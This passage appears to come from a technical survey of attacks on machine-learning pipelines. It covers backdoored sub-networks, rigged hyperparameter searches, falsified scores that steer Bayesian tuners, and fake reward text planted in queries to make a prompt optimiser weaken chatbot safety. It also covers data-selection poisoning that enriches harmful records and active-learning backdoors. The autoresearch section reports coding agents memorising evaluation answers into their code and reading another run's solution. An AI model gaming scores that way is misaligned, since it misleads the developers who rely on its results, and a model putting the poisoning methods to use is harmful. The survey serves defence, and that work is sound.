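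δ × (random sub-network's loss with the correct label) + p × (target's loss with the attacker's label)

where p is a constant, set to 3 in the main experiments, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the random sub-network is from the target. Distant sub-networks thus get a strong correction and similar ones a weak correction. The researchers measured distance by the amount of computation, by the layout of the layers, or by the share of the target's weights that the other sub-network also uses. That last measure is actually highest for the most similar sub-networks, so it corrects those most strongly. This may be why it spread the backdoor least on average.

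In the most selective attack, the trigger worked on 99.4% of images in the target sub-network and on at most 11.1% in any of 1,000 others. Its success rate was high enough to count as detectable in only four of the 1,000, so a defender would have to test 250 sub-networks on average to find one. In the least selective attack, 67 were detectable, and a defender would have to test 15 on average. Across 12 attacks, the mean number of sub-networks to test was about 66.

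The search would be harder than these averages suggest. For a 95% chance of finding one of the four, the defender would have to test about 750 sub-networks. The researchers also measured detectability with the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender would not have.

The defender can test only the sub-networks that the system might select, rather than testing at random. The supernet contains up to 10¹⁹ sub-networks, but the backdoor is useful to the attacker only in one that the system selects. If the car switches among five, the defender can test those five thoroughly. The paper does not examine this defence, which would require much more testing if the system could choose among thousands.

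A Georgia Tech press release describes attackers taking control of a self-driving taxi and holding its passengers hostage. The experiments tested only image classification, on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and did not use a vehicle.

### Search ranges that decide a comparison

The choice of ranges can also determine which of two good methods scores higher. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call this hyperparameter deception. Their main example is a well-known 2017 comparison of optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. In it, Wilson and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers and found that plain gradient descent did better than Adam, a popular rule that adapts the step size for each weight.

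At each step, Adam changes a weight by

η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients and v is an average of their squares. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is normally 10⁻⁸. Wilson and colleagues tuned the learning rate but kept ε at its usual value.

Suppose √v is 0.01 for one weight and 1 for another. With the usual ε, Adam divides the first weight's steps by about 0.01 and the second's by about 1, which scales up the first a hundredfold compared with the second. If ε is 10¹⁰, Adam divides both weights' steps by almost exactly 10¹⁰. With a learning rate of 6 × 10⁹, each weight then changes by about 0.6 times its own m, and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball, which is gradient descent with momentum.

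A search that allows very large values of ε therefore lets Adam behave like one of the optimisers it is compared with. When Cooper and colleagues searched such values, all the optimisers reached essentially the same accuracy, which contradicts the published conclusion. They ran each setting five times, and the original gap in accuracy looked statistically significant. More repetitions would not have helped, because they would have measured the same narrow range more precisely.

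In another example, Cooper and colleagues trained a language model with two forms of momentum, Heavy Ball and Nesterov. Nesterov did better when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Deleting five values from the longer list was therefore enough to reverse the ranking.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports similar sensitivity in language models, where slight deviations from an optimiser's best settings often change how optimisers rank. In one test, doubling the Soap optimiser's learning rate from its best value reduced Soap's advantage over another optimiser, Mars.

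An insider who wanted a particular supplier's model to win could exploit this sensitivity. Every score in the log would be genuine, unlike when scores are falsified or a MOSHI attack poisons the validation data. Changing the ranges could also weaken security without affecting accuracy. For example, an attacker might delete from Λ the momentum values that helped models resist backdoors in the Mithridates experiments. This would probably have little effect on the validation score, although nobody has tested it.

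### What a defended search guarantees and costs

To model the worst case, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to deceive the developer. It can run any permitted search with any ranges and any random seed, keep the logs it likes and erase the rest. It cannot falsify a result or control the random numbers that a seed produces. Its expected total running time cannot exceed a limit, t.

Let p be the claim that one method is better than the other. The developer's way of drawing conclusions is "t-non-deceptive" if

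not (the demon can make the developer conclude p within t, and can make the developer conclude not-p within t)

The Adam comparison fails this test because one search leads to p and another to not-p. Passing the test means only that the demon cannot produce whichever answer it wants, so a conclusion that passes can still be wrong.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a modified random search passes this test. The developer runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K and draws a conclusion from each group. The developer accepts a claim only if all R conclusions are the same, and otherwise concludes nothing. If each group is equally likely to favour either method, the demon needs an average of two attempts to get the answer it wants with one group, and 1,024 with ten.

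The guarantee requires

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions may differ. No region of settings may be more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. If t is measured in trials, an honest developer's cost grows only with its square root, so a demon with four times the budget merely doubles the number of trials required.

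The number of trials the developer needs rises much faster with γ. Suppose the demon can run 100,000 trials and each group contains ten trials. If γ is 0.1, the likelihoods may differ by about 11%, and the developer needs 165 groups, or 1,650 trials. If γ is 1, the likelihoods may differ by a factor of 2.7, and the developer needs about 148,000 trials, which is more than the demon can run.

If one permitted range includes values that another excludes, no finite γ exists and the theorem gives no protection. The theorem therefore does not cover the Adam example, where one search fixed ε at 10⁻⁸ and the other allowed values up to 10¹². The developer must first set the limits of the ranges some other way.

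Cooper and colleagues did this by starting with values of ε from 10⁻¹² to 10¹² and narrowing the range around the best results, which left 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They then ran 200 random trials per optimiser. To save computation, they replaced the unanimous groups with 10,000 small random samples of trials and took a majority verdict from each. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to this version.

| Comparison | Samples concluding that Adam's rival is not better | Agreement required | Conclusion |
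|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent and Adam | 78.8% | 75% | Not better |
| Gradient descent and Adam | 78.8% | 80% or 90% | None |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 83.2% | 75% or 80% | Not better |
| Heavy Ball and Adam | 83.2% | 90% | None |

Even here, the ranges may have influenced the outcome. The researchers drew Heavy Ball's learning rates from almost 0 to almost 1, and dozens of its 200 trials ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. They kept Adam's learning rate, divided by ε, between 0.5 and 0.7, where Adam worked well. Heavy Ball could have lost many comparisons because its range included more bad settings, even if its best settings were as good as Adam's.

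### Checking the search space

The simplest defence is to review Λ as carefully as code and to compare it with the last approved version before each search. A reviewer would easily spot 300 copies of one operation. Two bad operations are harder to spot, but the developer could feed a few images through each operation and check for outputs that are constant, invalid or mostly random. This test would expose the dropout layer and the noise but miss the identity operation, which is legitimate until somebody adds many copies.

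Reviewers should also look for missing values, which are harder to notice than added ones. Cooper and colleagues recommend ranges wide enough to include values at which performance starts to fall, so a best value at the edge of its range suggests that better ones may lie outside it. Checking the edges would not reveal a gap in the middle of a list, such as the missing learning rates in the Nesterov example.

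A developer can check whether the search was worth running by training a standard network and a few random ones from an approved search space, which the search should beat. This test would catch every search space attack that left an error above 60%. The wrong labels in the DARTS experiments would be harder to detect, because they left the result only 0.5 to 0.7 points below the random networks. Results varied by up to about half a point between runs, so the developer would have to repeat the search several times. Baselines would not reveal a VillainNet backdoor, since accuracy on ordinary images stays normal.

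To compare two methods, the developer can repeat the search several times, each time drawing the limits of every range at random within wide, approved bounds. If the winner changes with the limits, neither method is clearly better. Random limits would give less influence to an attacker who proposes a range that favors one method, but each draw requires a complete search.

Methods being compared should also get the same tuning. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning on the test set gives a model an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data, but that rankings rarely change when all models are tuned on the test set. An attacker could therefore gain more by giving one candidate extra tuning than by lowering the standard for all.

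Outsiders can check for unequal treatment only if developers report how they searched. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, asks researchers to report the values they tried, the number of trials for each optimiser, the rule for choosing the winner and whether every method had the same tuning budget. Such a report can still omit unwelcome trials, for example if an attacker erases their logs. Billing records from the computing cluster provide an independent check. If they show enough computing time for 600 training runs but the report lists 200, the developer should ask what the remaining time was used for.

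## False scores fed to an automatic tuner

An automatic tuner can choose poor settings if someone falsifies the scores it receives, even when the search space is sound and the validation data is clean. The attacker might control the program that reports the scores, be a client in federated learning, or have write access to the stored results. Bayesian optimisation is especially vulnerable because it uses earlier scores to choose each trial, so one false score can steer it away from good settings before it has tried them.

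### How one false score changes the next trial

Bayesian optimisation often uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of any setting from the scores of similar ones. For each setting x, it gives a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tried and larger elsewhere. A well-known rule called GP-UCB picks the setting with the highest value of

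μ(x) + √β σ(x)

The second term is an uncertainty bonus, and β controls its size. Without the bonus, the tuner might never try settings whose scores are highly uncertain.

Suppose a developer wants to compare a low, a medium and a high learning rate, whose true validation accuracies are 90%, 92% and 83%. Before any trial, the Gaussian process predicts 80% for each, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and √β is 2. It treats neighbouring rates as similar (a correlation of 0.6) and the low and high rates as almost unrelated (0.1). The tuner tries the low rate first. The table shows the predicted mean plus the bonus for each rate after an honest report of 90% and after a false report of 82%:

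| Learning rate | After an honest 90% | After a false 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.0 + 0 = 90.0 | 82.0 + 0 = 82.0 |
| Medium | 86.0 + 8.0 = **94.0** | 81.2 + 8.0 = 89.2 |
| High | 81.0 + 9.9 = 90.9 | 80.2 + 9.9 = **90.1** |

The tuner tries the medium rate after the true report and finds the best setting, but it tries the high rate after the false one. If the developer can do only two runs, the false report leads them to deploy a model with 83% accuracy instead of 92%. Any false score below 83% would have had the same effect.

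If the tuner had a third run, it would try the medium rate, because that rate's mean plus bonus would then be 88.6, versus 83 for the high rate. An attacker who wants the high rate to win a longer search therefore has to falsify the medium rate's score too.

### Steering the tuner to a chosen region

*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2022) studies attackers who feed a tuner false scores throughout a search. (In a bandit problem, somebody repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward.) The attacker chooses a target region of settings and lowers scores outside it until the best reported score lies inside. The attacker leaves scores inside the region unchanged, so once the tuner settles there, no more falsification is needed.

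They designed three main attacks:

- The subtraction attack lowers the scores only around peaks outside the target region that would otherwise win. The attacker has to know where these peaks are, which is difficult with more than two hyperparameters.
- The clipping attack caps every score outside the region at a fixed margin below the best score inside it.
- The aggressive subtraction attack lowers every score outside the region by the same amount. The attacker does not need to know the true scores, as long as the amount is large enough.

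If the attacker in the example wants the high learning rate to win, they can use clipping with a margin of 1 point and report both other rates as 82%, which changes the scores by a total of 8 + 10 = 18 points. With aggressive subtraction, they must subtract more than 9 points, the gap between the scores of the medium and high rates. If they subtract 10, they report the low rate as 80% and the medium rate as 82%, a total change of 20 points.

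In all three attacks, the attacker sees which setting the tuner is trying before falsifying its score. Han and Scarlett classify clipping as requiring knowledge of the true scores for every setting. But an attacker who sits between the scoring program and the tuner sees each true score as it arrives, and would need to know in advance only the best score in the target region.

### How much falsification an attack needs

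Han and Scarlett measure an attacker's budget by adding up the sizes of all the falsifications. They prove that an attack can succeed with a budget of at most

B₀ × N₀

where B₀ is the largest single falsification. N₀ is the most trials that the tuner would spend on clearly inferior settings if the falsified scores were real. The proof uses the tuner's own efficiency. A good tuner soon stops trying settings that score badly, so it soon stops trying the settings whose scores the attacker has to falsify. A more efficient tuner is therefore cheaper to mislead.

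For GP-UCB and scores that vary smoothly with the settings, N₀ grows slowly with the length of the search, for example as its square root, so a search 100 times as long would need only 10 times the budget. The theorem requires the falsified scores to vary smoothly too. It also requires every near-best setting under those scores to lie in the target region, where the attacker changes nothing. Clipping breaks the smoothness condition but worked well in the experiments.

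The experiments used standard test functions with one, two or six inputs, and a simulation with three or four inputs, in which a robot pushes an object towards a target. None involved tuning a machine learning model. Han and Scarlett ran each attack 300 times per function, with 30 levels of aggressiveness and 10 starting conditions. Each search had 100 trials for functions with one or two inputs and 250 for the others.

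To compare functions, they divided the total falsification by the range between a function's highest and lowest values. For most functions, at least one attack sent most trials to the target region with a ratio of about 1 or less. In the learning rate example, where the range is 9 points, the ratio for clipping is 2.

Clipping was usually the most efficient attack. It did worse on a bowl-shaped function with a single peak outside the target region, probably because it left a large flat area that the tuner kept exploring. Aggressive subtraction worked better on this function because it kept the bowl shape and only moved it down.

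Attacks that were too cautious could fail and still require a lot of falsification. With a clipping margin of zero, settings outside the target region looked as good as the best one inside, so the tuner kept returning to them and the attacker had to keep falsifying their scores. Han and Scarlett conclude that an attacker who is unsure should falsify too much rather than too little. They also tried an attack that adjusted its aggressiveness during the search, and it worked on three functions that each took one input.

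### What robust tuners guarantee

The usual measure of a tuner's performance is regret, the total amount by which the trials' true scores fall below the best possible score. A useful guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average shortfall per trial approaches zero.

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, gave the first such guarantee for Gaussian processes with falsified scores. Their basic method increases the uncertainty bonus in proportion to the attacker's total budget, C, which keeps the tuner from abandoning a region because of a few bad scores. In their illustration, ordinary GP-UCB ruled out the best setting early and kept sampling around a worse peak, while the robust version found it once the attacker had used up the budget.

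This protection adds regret of about C√(γT), where T is the number of trials and γ measures how much the tuner can learn from them. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) reduced the added regret to about Cγ^(3/2). With 50,000 trials and γ = 20, C is multiplied by about 1,000 in the older bound and 89 in the newer one, ignoring constants.

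The 2022 method tries each setting several times and averages the scores. An attacker who lowers one of four scores by 8 points lowers the average by only 2, and must take a total of 32 points off the scores to lower it by 8. In tests on a function with two inputs, the clipping and aggressive subtraction attacks led GP-UCB to a worse setting, but both robust methods withstood them. The older robust method generally had lower regret than the newer one, although the older method's guarantee is weaker.

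These tests used 50,000 trials on only 100 possible settings. If each trial were a ten-minute training run, the search would take almost a year on one machine. Both guarantees also require the developer to know a limit on the total falsification. An attacker who controls the scoring program has no such limit and can falsify every repeat of a trial.

A limit on total size also fails if a single score is wildly wrong. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) instead limits the number of false scores and lets each be arbitrarily large. Its Gaussian process gives full weight to scores within a set distance of a reference prediction and progressively less to those further away. Without false scores, the regret guarantee is the same as for GP-UCB.

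It can tolerate only a small number of false scores. In the version with a fixed reference prediction, that number can grow almost as fast as the fourth root of the number of trials, so a search 16 times as long tolerates about twice as many. In the version that updates the reference prediction during the search, growth is limited to the seventh root, so doubling the number takes a search 128 times as long.

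Unlike the earlier studies, this one includes a real tuning task, in which the tuner chose the learning rate and weight decay of a CIFAR-10 image classifier over 140 trials. The attacker crashed about five of the early trials, and the tuner recorded each crash as a score of −2. Standard Bayesian optimisation then avoided good settings, while the robust versions largely ignored the crashes.

Accuracy can't be negative, so a check for impossible values would also have caught these scores. A false 82% in place of 90% is harder to catch because it could easily fall within the range that gets full weight. The theorem covers such scores only if the developer allows for enough of them in advance. In the experiments, the tuner estimated the number of false scores by counting those outside that range, so it would have missed plausible ones.

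Han and Scarlett tested two simpler defences, a larger uncertainty bonus and a Gaussian process set to a higher noise level. Both forced attackers to change the scores more, though not dramatically more. They worked better against the subtraction attack than against clipping or aggressive subtraction, which lower scores across most of the search space and so look less like noise.

A developer could also retrain a few candidates and score them with separate code on another machine. These should include early trials that scored badly, such as the low learning rate in the example. By the end of a successful attack, most trials are in the target region and have accurate scores, so checking only the winner and the latest trials would reveal nothing.

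### Prompt optimisers that learn from feedback

Developers also tune the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's query. A prompt optimiser automates this with a second language model, or another copy of the same one. This model reads a batch of queries, the responses and their scores, then writes a new prompt that should score higher.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use this process to make a chatbot less safe. They started with a prompt that only told the model to be a helpful assistant, and ran the TextGrad optimiser for 50 steps with ten queries per step. GPT-4.1 served as both the chatbot and the optimiser. The training queries were harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset, and a separate model scored the responses for helpfulness.

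The attack success rate is the share of 300 other harmful requests that the chatbot answered harmfully. The table gives the rate before optimisation and the highest rate for the prompt at any later step, which may not be the last step. The increases are the published figures, and some differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two rates because of rounding.

| Condition | Before | Highest | Increase |
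|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, honest helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, honest correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmfulness scores in place of helpfulness scores | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Fake scores inside the queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Fake scores, honest correctness scores | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Fake scores, only 10% of queries from HarmBench | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
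| Fake scores with the highlighting defence | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Harmful queries alone made the chatbot slightly safer when the scores measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser added instructions to refuse harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness scores also rewarded harmless answers, so they switched to scores for correctness. The same queries then raised the success rate by 0.18, although nobody had falsified a score. A developer could switch to correctness scores for innocent reasons.

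Manipulated feedback did much more damage. The attacker replaced the helpfulness scores with harmfulness scores but left the optimiser's instructions to maximise helpfulness unchanged. The optimiser receives feedback only as numbers, with no indication of what they measure. The success rate rose by 0.48, and by 0.45 with a different optimiser called Trace.

In the fake-reward attack, the attacker can submit queries but cannot access the scoring model. The attacker ends each query with text that imitates a score, high for requests likely to produce a harmful response and low for the rest. The optimiser receives queries and real scores together as text, so it can treat the fake score as real. A tuner that receives each score in a separate numerical field does not have this weakness.

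The highlighting defence puts markers around each query so the optimiser can identify everything between them as user input. This cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the average helpfulness score. However, an attacker who knew the markers might imitate them, for example to close the query early. Random markers that change with every batch would make this harder, but Zhao and colleagues did not test imitated markers or random ones.

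They suggest scoring responses with several independent models and looking for large disagreements, which might expose a scorer that rewards harm. A more direct safety test would be for the developer to run every new prompt against a fixed set of harmful requests before deployment and reject any prompt that raises their success rate. A rise from 0.07 to 0.54 would be obvious even with 100 requests.

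### Malicious votes in federated tuning

In federated learning, the clients may compute the scores themselves. If the server averages the losses from 100 clients, a single false loss of 1,000 for a good candidate raises that candidate's average by about 10, which would almost certainly eliminate it.

*DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) uses votes instead. Each client trains every candidate on its own data and votes for the few that do best, five in the main experiments. The clients add random noise to their votes to protect privacy, and a cryptographic protocol reveals only the totals to the server. The candidate with the most votes wins.

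Voting limits the influence of a client that submits its vote in the required format. Suppose honest clients give a good candidate 60 votes and a bad one 45. Ten malicious clients that vote for the bad candidate raise its total only to 55. But the noise added for privacy is more likely to reverse a small lead than a large one. If the noise in the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 5 votes, cutting the lead from 15 votes to 5 raises the bad candidate's chance of finishing ahead from about 0.1% to 16%.

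Because the protocol hides individual votes, it also hides cheating. A client that enters 16 votes for the bad candidate instead of one raises that candidate's total to 61, and the server receives only the total. Liebenow and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a malicious client's influence potentially unlimited. They propose using GOPA, a summation protocol that allows each client's input to be checked without revealing it. Such a check could reject the 16 votes but could not determine whether an ordinary vote was honest.

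A malicious server could report the wrong winner. Liebenow and colleagues discuss these attacks in an appendix but do not test them, and their privacy analysis assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

### Coding agents that game the score

A tuning loop can also produce a misleading score without an attacker. In a pattern called autoresearch, a coding agent edits a program, runs a fixed evaluation, keeps the change if the score improves and repeats without supervision. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularised the pattern by having agents improve a language model's training script, including its hyperparameters.

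*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) used the same loop on a different kind of program. The agents wrote code that identifies which Quran verses appear in a speech recognition transcript and splits the transcript by verse. The score added up the errors in identifying verses, splitting transcripts and rejecting recordings that were not recitation. Zero was perfect, and the empty starting program scored 2.0.

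The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 three times each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, they scored the agents on the same 258 recordings the agents could use to improve their code. When the code made a mistake, the evaluation printed the correct answer.

All six runs arrived at much the same method. Claude Code then stopped, after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average score of 0.078. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and averaged 0.007, partly by writing answers to individual recordings into its code. One run's program had a table entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse. The final Codex programs each contained 19 to 41 verse numbers, while the Claude Code programs contained none.

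The instructions did not forbid this. The researchers say that three runs on one task do not show a lasting trait in either agent. They also cite EvilGenie, a benchmark designed to make cheating easy, on which both agents cheated.

For a second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings and told both agents they had done so. They also stopped printing correct answers and isolated the runs from each other. The agents started again from the empty program, and the final Codex programs no longer contained any verse numbers. The researchers made all these changes at once, so the study does not show which one stopped the memorising.

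| Average score in the second study (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 151 recordings used for improvement | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| 107 held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex led on the visible recordings but had a worse average than Claude Code on the full held-out score because of one mistake. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitation, and one Codex run failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to that run's score. Without the rejection error, Codex did better than Claude Code and its three runs were more consistent.

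The held-out data therefore showed that the visible score had exaggerated the difference between the agents, but did not show that Codex's method was poor. The best program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built program it later replaced in the researchers' app. The study did not test the memorising programs from the first study on new recordings.

This kind of gaming differs from poisoning because nobody tampered with the scores. In the first study, Codex's scores accurately measured how its programs did on those recordings, but were poor evidence of how they would do on others. Scoring a program again with independent code would expose a falsified score but would only confirm a gamed one, so detecting gaming requires fresh data. Fresh data can also expose a falsified score, but only if the attacker does not control the program that computes the new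 score.

The agents also found information the researchers had not meant to share. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution through their shared version history. Claude Code runs twice saved notes for future runs in the agent's long-term memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected attempt and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project, without the history or the held-out recordings. They recommend checking an agent's memory after every run and reporting each part of the score separately.

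## Data selection rounds that concentrate poison

Developers of language models often collect far more text than they need, score every record automatically and train only on the best-scoring part. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common method for web pages, in which developers train a classifier to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary pages and keep the pages it ranks highest. Some pipelines select data more than once. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a method that recomputes the scores during training, for example after every pass through the data, and updates the selection.

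This kind of selection removes a lot of crude poison. But if an attacker writes harmful records that score well, the selector discards a larger fraction of the clean records than of the poisoned ones, so poison makes up a larger share of the data that remains.

### How selection changes the share of poison

Suppose a pool of 10,000 records contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and the selector keeps 600 of the poisoned records and 900 of the 9,000 clean ones. Poisoned records then make up 40% of the 1,500 selected, compared with 10% of the pool. Their share rises even though the selector removes 400 of them, because it also removes 8,100 clean records.

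In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) call the ratio of these two shares the enrichment, E, and express it as

E = Sp / (r·Sp + (1 − r)·Sc)

where r is the share of poison in the pool, Sp is the fraction of poisoned records that survive selection and Sc is the fraction of clean records that survive. In the example, E = 0.6/(0.06 + 0.09) = 4. Enrichment is above 1 whenever poison survives at a higher rate than clean data. The average score of the poison does not matter, only how much of it lies above the cut-off.

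The denominator is the fraction of the whole pool that the developer keeps. Since Sp cannot exceed 1, enrichment can reach at most 1/0.15, or 6.67, when the developer keeps the top 15%, and 20 when the developer keeps the top 5%. Stricter selection can therefore concentrate poison more.

A selected set can have high enrichment and still contain little poison. In one test that kept the top 5%, enrichment rose from 7.04 to 12.81 as the share of poison in the pool fell from 10% to 0.5%, but the share of poison in the selected set fell from about 70% to about 6%.

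Repeated selection can concentrate the poison further. If a second filter had the same survival rates as the first, it would keep 360 of the 600 poisoned records and 90 of the 900 clean ones, making the final set 80% poison. Later training can also strengthen the poison's effect without selecting any records. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that clean reinforcement learning raised a backdoor's success rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training.

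### Records that score well and still do harm

Ren and colleagues call their attack utility-hijacking. The attacker is a supplier who submits instruction-response pairs for instruction tuning. The attacker cannot change the selector, the clean data, the training code or the tests, and does not find out which pairs the developer kept. They can rank their own drafts with a copy of the selector, but the ranking does not show which drafts will be kept, because the cut-off also depends on everyone else's pairs.

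The attacker wants a poisoned record to score well enough to be selected and still do harm, but these aims conflict. Records with blunt harmful content tend to score badly, and editing them to raise their scores tends to remove that content. For example, a record meant to train a model to refuse harmless requests has to contain a refusal, which a selector may rate as a poor answer.

The attacker therefore keeps the harmful content, or payload, constant and varies the rest. For each instruction, the attacker uses some highly ranked records as style examples and generates several responses that carry the payload. The attacker then scores the responses with their copy of the selector and submits the highest-scoring one that still carries the payload. This takes a single pass and requires no model training.

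### Results by selector and payload

The researchers tested three payloads: refusals of harmless requests, false facts, and code with one of three known security weaknesses. Among the selectors, IFD estimates how difficult a record is for a model, while DEITA and AlpaGasus rate its quality. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) explains that LESS compares a record's gradient with the gradients of validation examples. Altering those examples could therefore presumably change which training records LESS selects.

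In these tests, about 9% or 10% of the pool was poisoned in most cases (6% for insecure code), and the developer kept the top 15%:

| Payload | Selector | Enrichment | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusals | LESS | 5.18 | 19% refusals, compared with 1% after random selection |
| Refusals | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
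| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Accuracy fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 cases over three runs; 0 without poison |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | Not tested |

DEITA kept all 93 poisoned records of insecure code, so its enrichment of 6.67 for that poison is the highest possible. It slightly diluted the refusals. IFD concentrated refusals but rejected all the insecure code. LESS also concentrated refusals but almost eliminated false facts, with an enrichment of 0.09. A developer therefore cannot establish that a selector is safe by testing it on only one kind of poison.

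Most of the enrichment came from choosing the best-scoring response. Without that step, the enrichment of refusals under IFD was only 1.21. Larger scoring models did not help the defender. With false facts and IFD, enrichment rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the scoring model grew from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, perhaps because the attacker's copy of the selector improved too.

Ordinary performance tests would miss these attacks. General knowledge scores changed by about one point at most, and the models with insecure code still solved about as many programming problems.

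The experiments on false facts suggest that the share of poison can matter more than the number of poisoned records. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool, with 500 poisoned records among 5,500, lost 3.4 points on the truthfulness test, a drop that was not statistically significant. After IFD reduced the set to 825 records, 200 of them poisoned, the drop was 6.2 points. In a single run, 200 poisoned records drawn at random lowered the score by exactly as much as the 200 that IFD chose, so the high-scoring ones were not especially harmful.

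In a different setting, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number of poisoned examples fixed and found that backdoor success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the attacker used. This may help explain why refusals reached 94% under IFD but only 19% under LESS, although both methods enriched the poison by similar amounts.

A developer can estimate the risk before training by writing some poison of a known type, scoring it and measuring the share that scores above the cut-off for clean records. In six pairs of selector and payload, this share was at least 59.6% where poison concentrated and at most 0.8% where it did not. The check takes one round of scoring, but it covers only payloads the developer has thought of.

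### When stricter filtering increases the harm

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!*, tested poison that makes a language model comply with dangerous requests. They mixed 100 poisoned records with 1,900 clean ones and used DataMan, a quality scorer, to discard the lowest-scoring 90%. Another model then rated the trained model's answers to dangerous requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B:

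| Poison | Poisoned records kept | Harm score without filtering | Harm score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| Openly harmful records | 0 of 100 | 4.42 | 1.87 |
| Harmless-looking records chosen for their effect | 39 of 100 | 2.51 | 2.05 |
| Records rewritten to score well | 91 of 100 | 2.55 | 3.30 |

The filter worked well against openly harmful records, but it raised the share of rewritten records from 5% of the original mixture to 46% of what remained (91 of 200). The model became more harmful than it would have been without filtering. On two other models, filtering barely changed the harm scores, which went from 3.94 to 4.01 on one and from 3.42 to 3.43 on the other.

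The researchers wrote these records with TextGrad, the optimiser from the experiments on system prompts. It first rewrote each record so that its gradient resembled those of openly harmful records. It then kept rewriting the record, with a penalty whenever the quality score fell below a threshold.

An attacker can mislead some selectors without having a copy of them. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. Three classifiers that rate how educational a page is then accepted between 5% and just over 7% of pages that they would have rejected in the original wording. The pages were not poisoned, but an attacker could rewrite poisoned pages in the same way.

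### Backdoors in active learning

Active learning helps a developer who has many unlabelled examples but can pay to label only a few. A program picks the examples the current model is least sure about, people label them, the developer trains the model further, and the process repeats.

One common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the model's probabilities for the classes. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. The program would request a label for the second image first.

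Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, used this rule to get backdoored images into the training set. Their attacker can see the model and alter some new images before they enter the pool, but cannot change the labels. The attacker picks images of the target class for which the model's predictions are already uncertain and adds a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The attacker then tries small changes such as noise, blur or brightness, and keeps the version with the highest entropy. People label the image correctly, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that class.

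The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the program had selected after ten rounds, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned. The steps are the attacker's rounds of optimisation on each image, not rounds of active learning. The last column gives the final success rate of the backdoor after 15 steps.

| Selection rule | No steps | 5 steps | 15 steps | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
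| Random | 7.6% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 14.6% | 24.3% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Highest entropy | 29.1% | 75.9% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest top probability | 28.5% | 79.7% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

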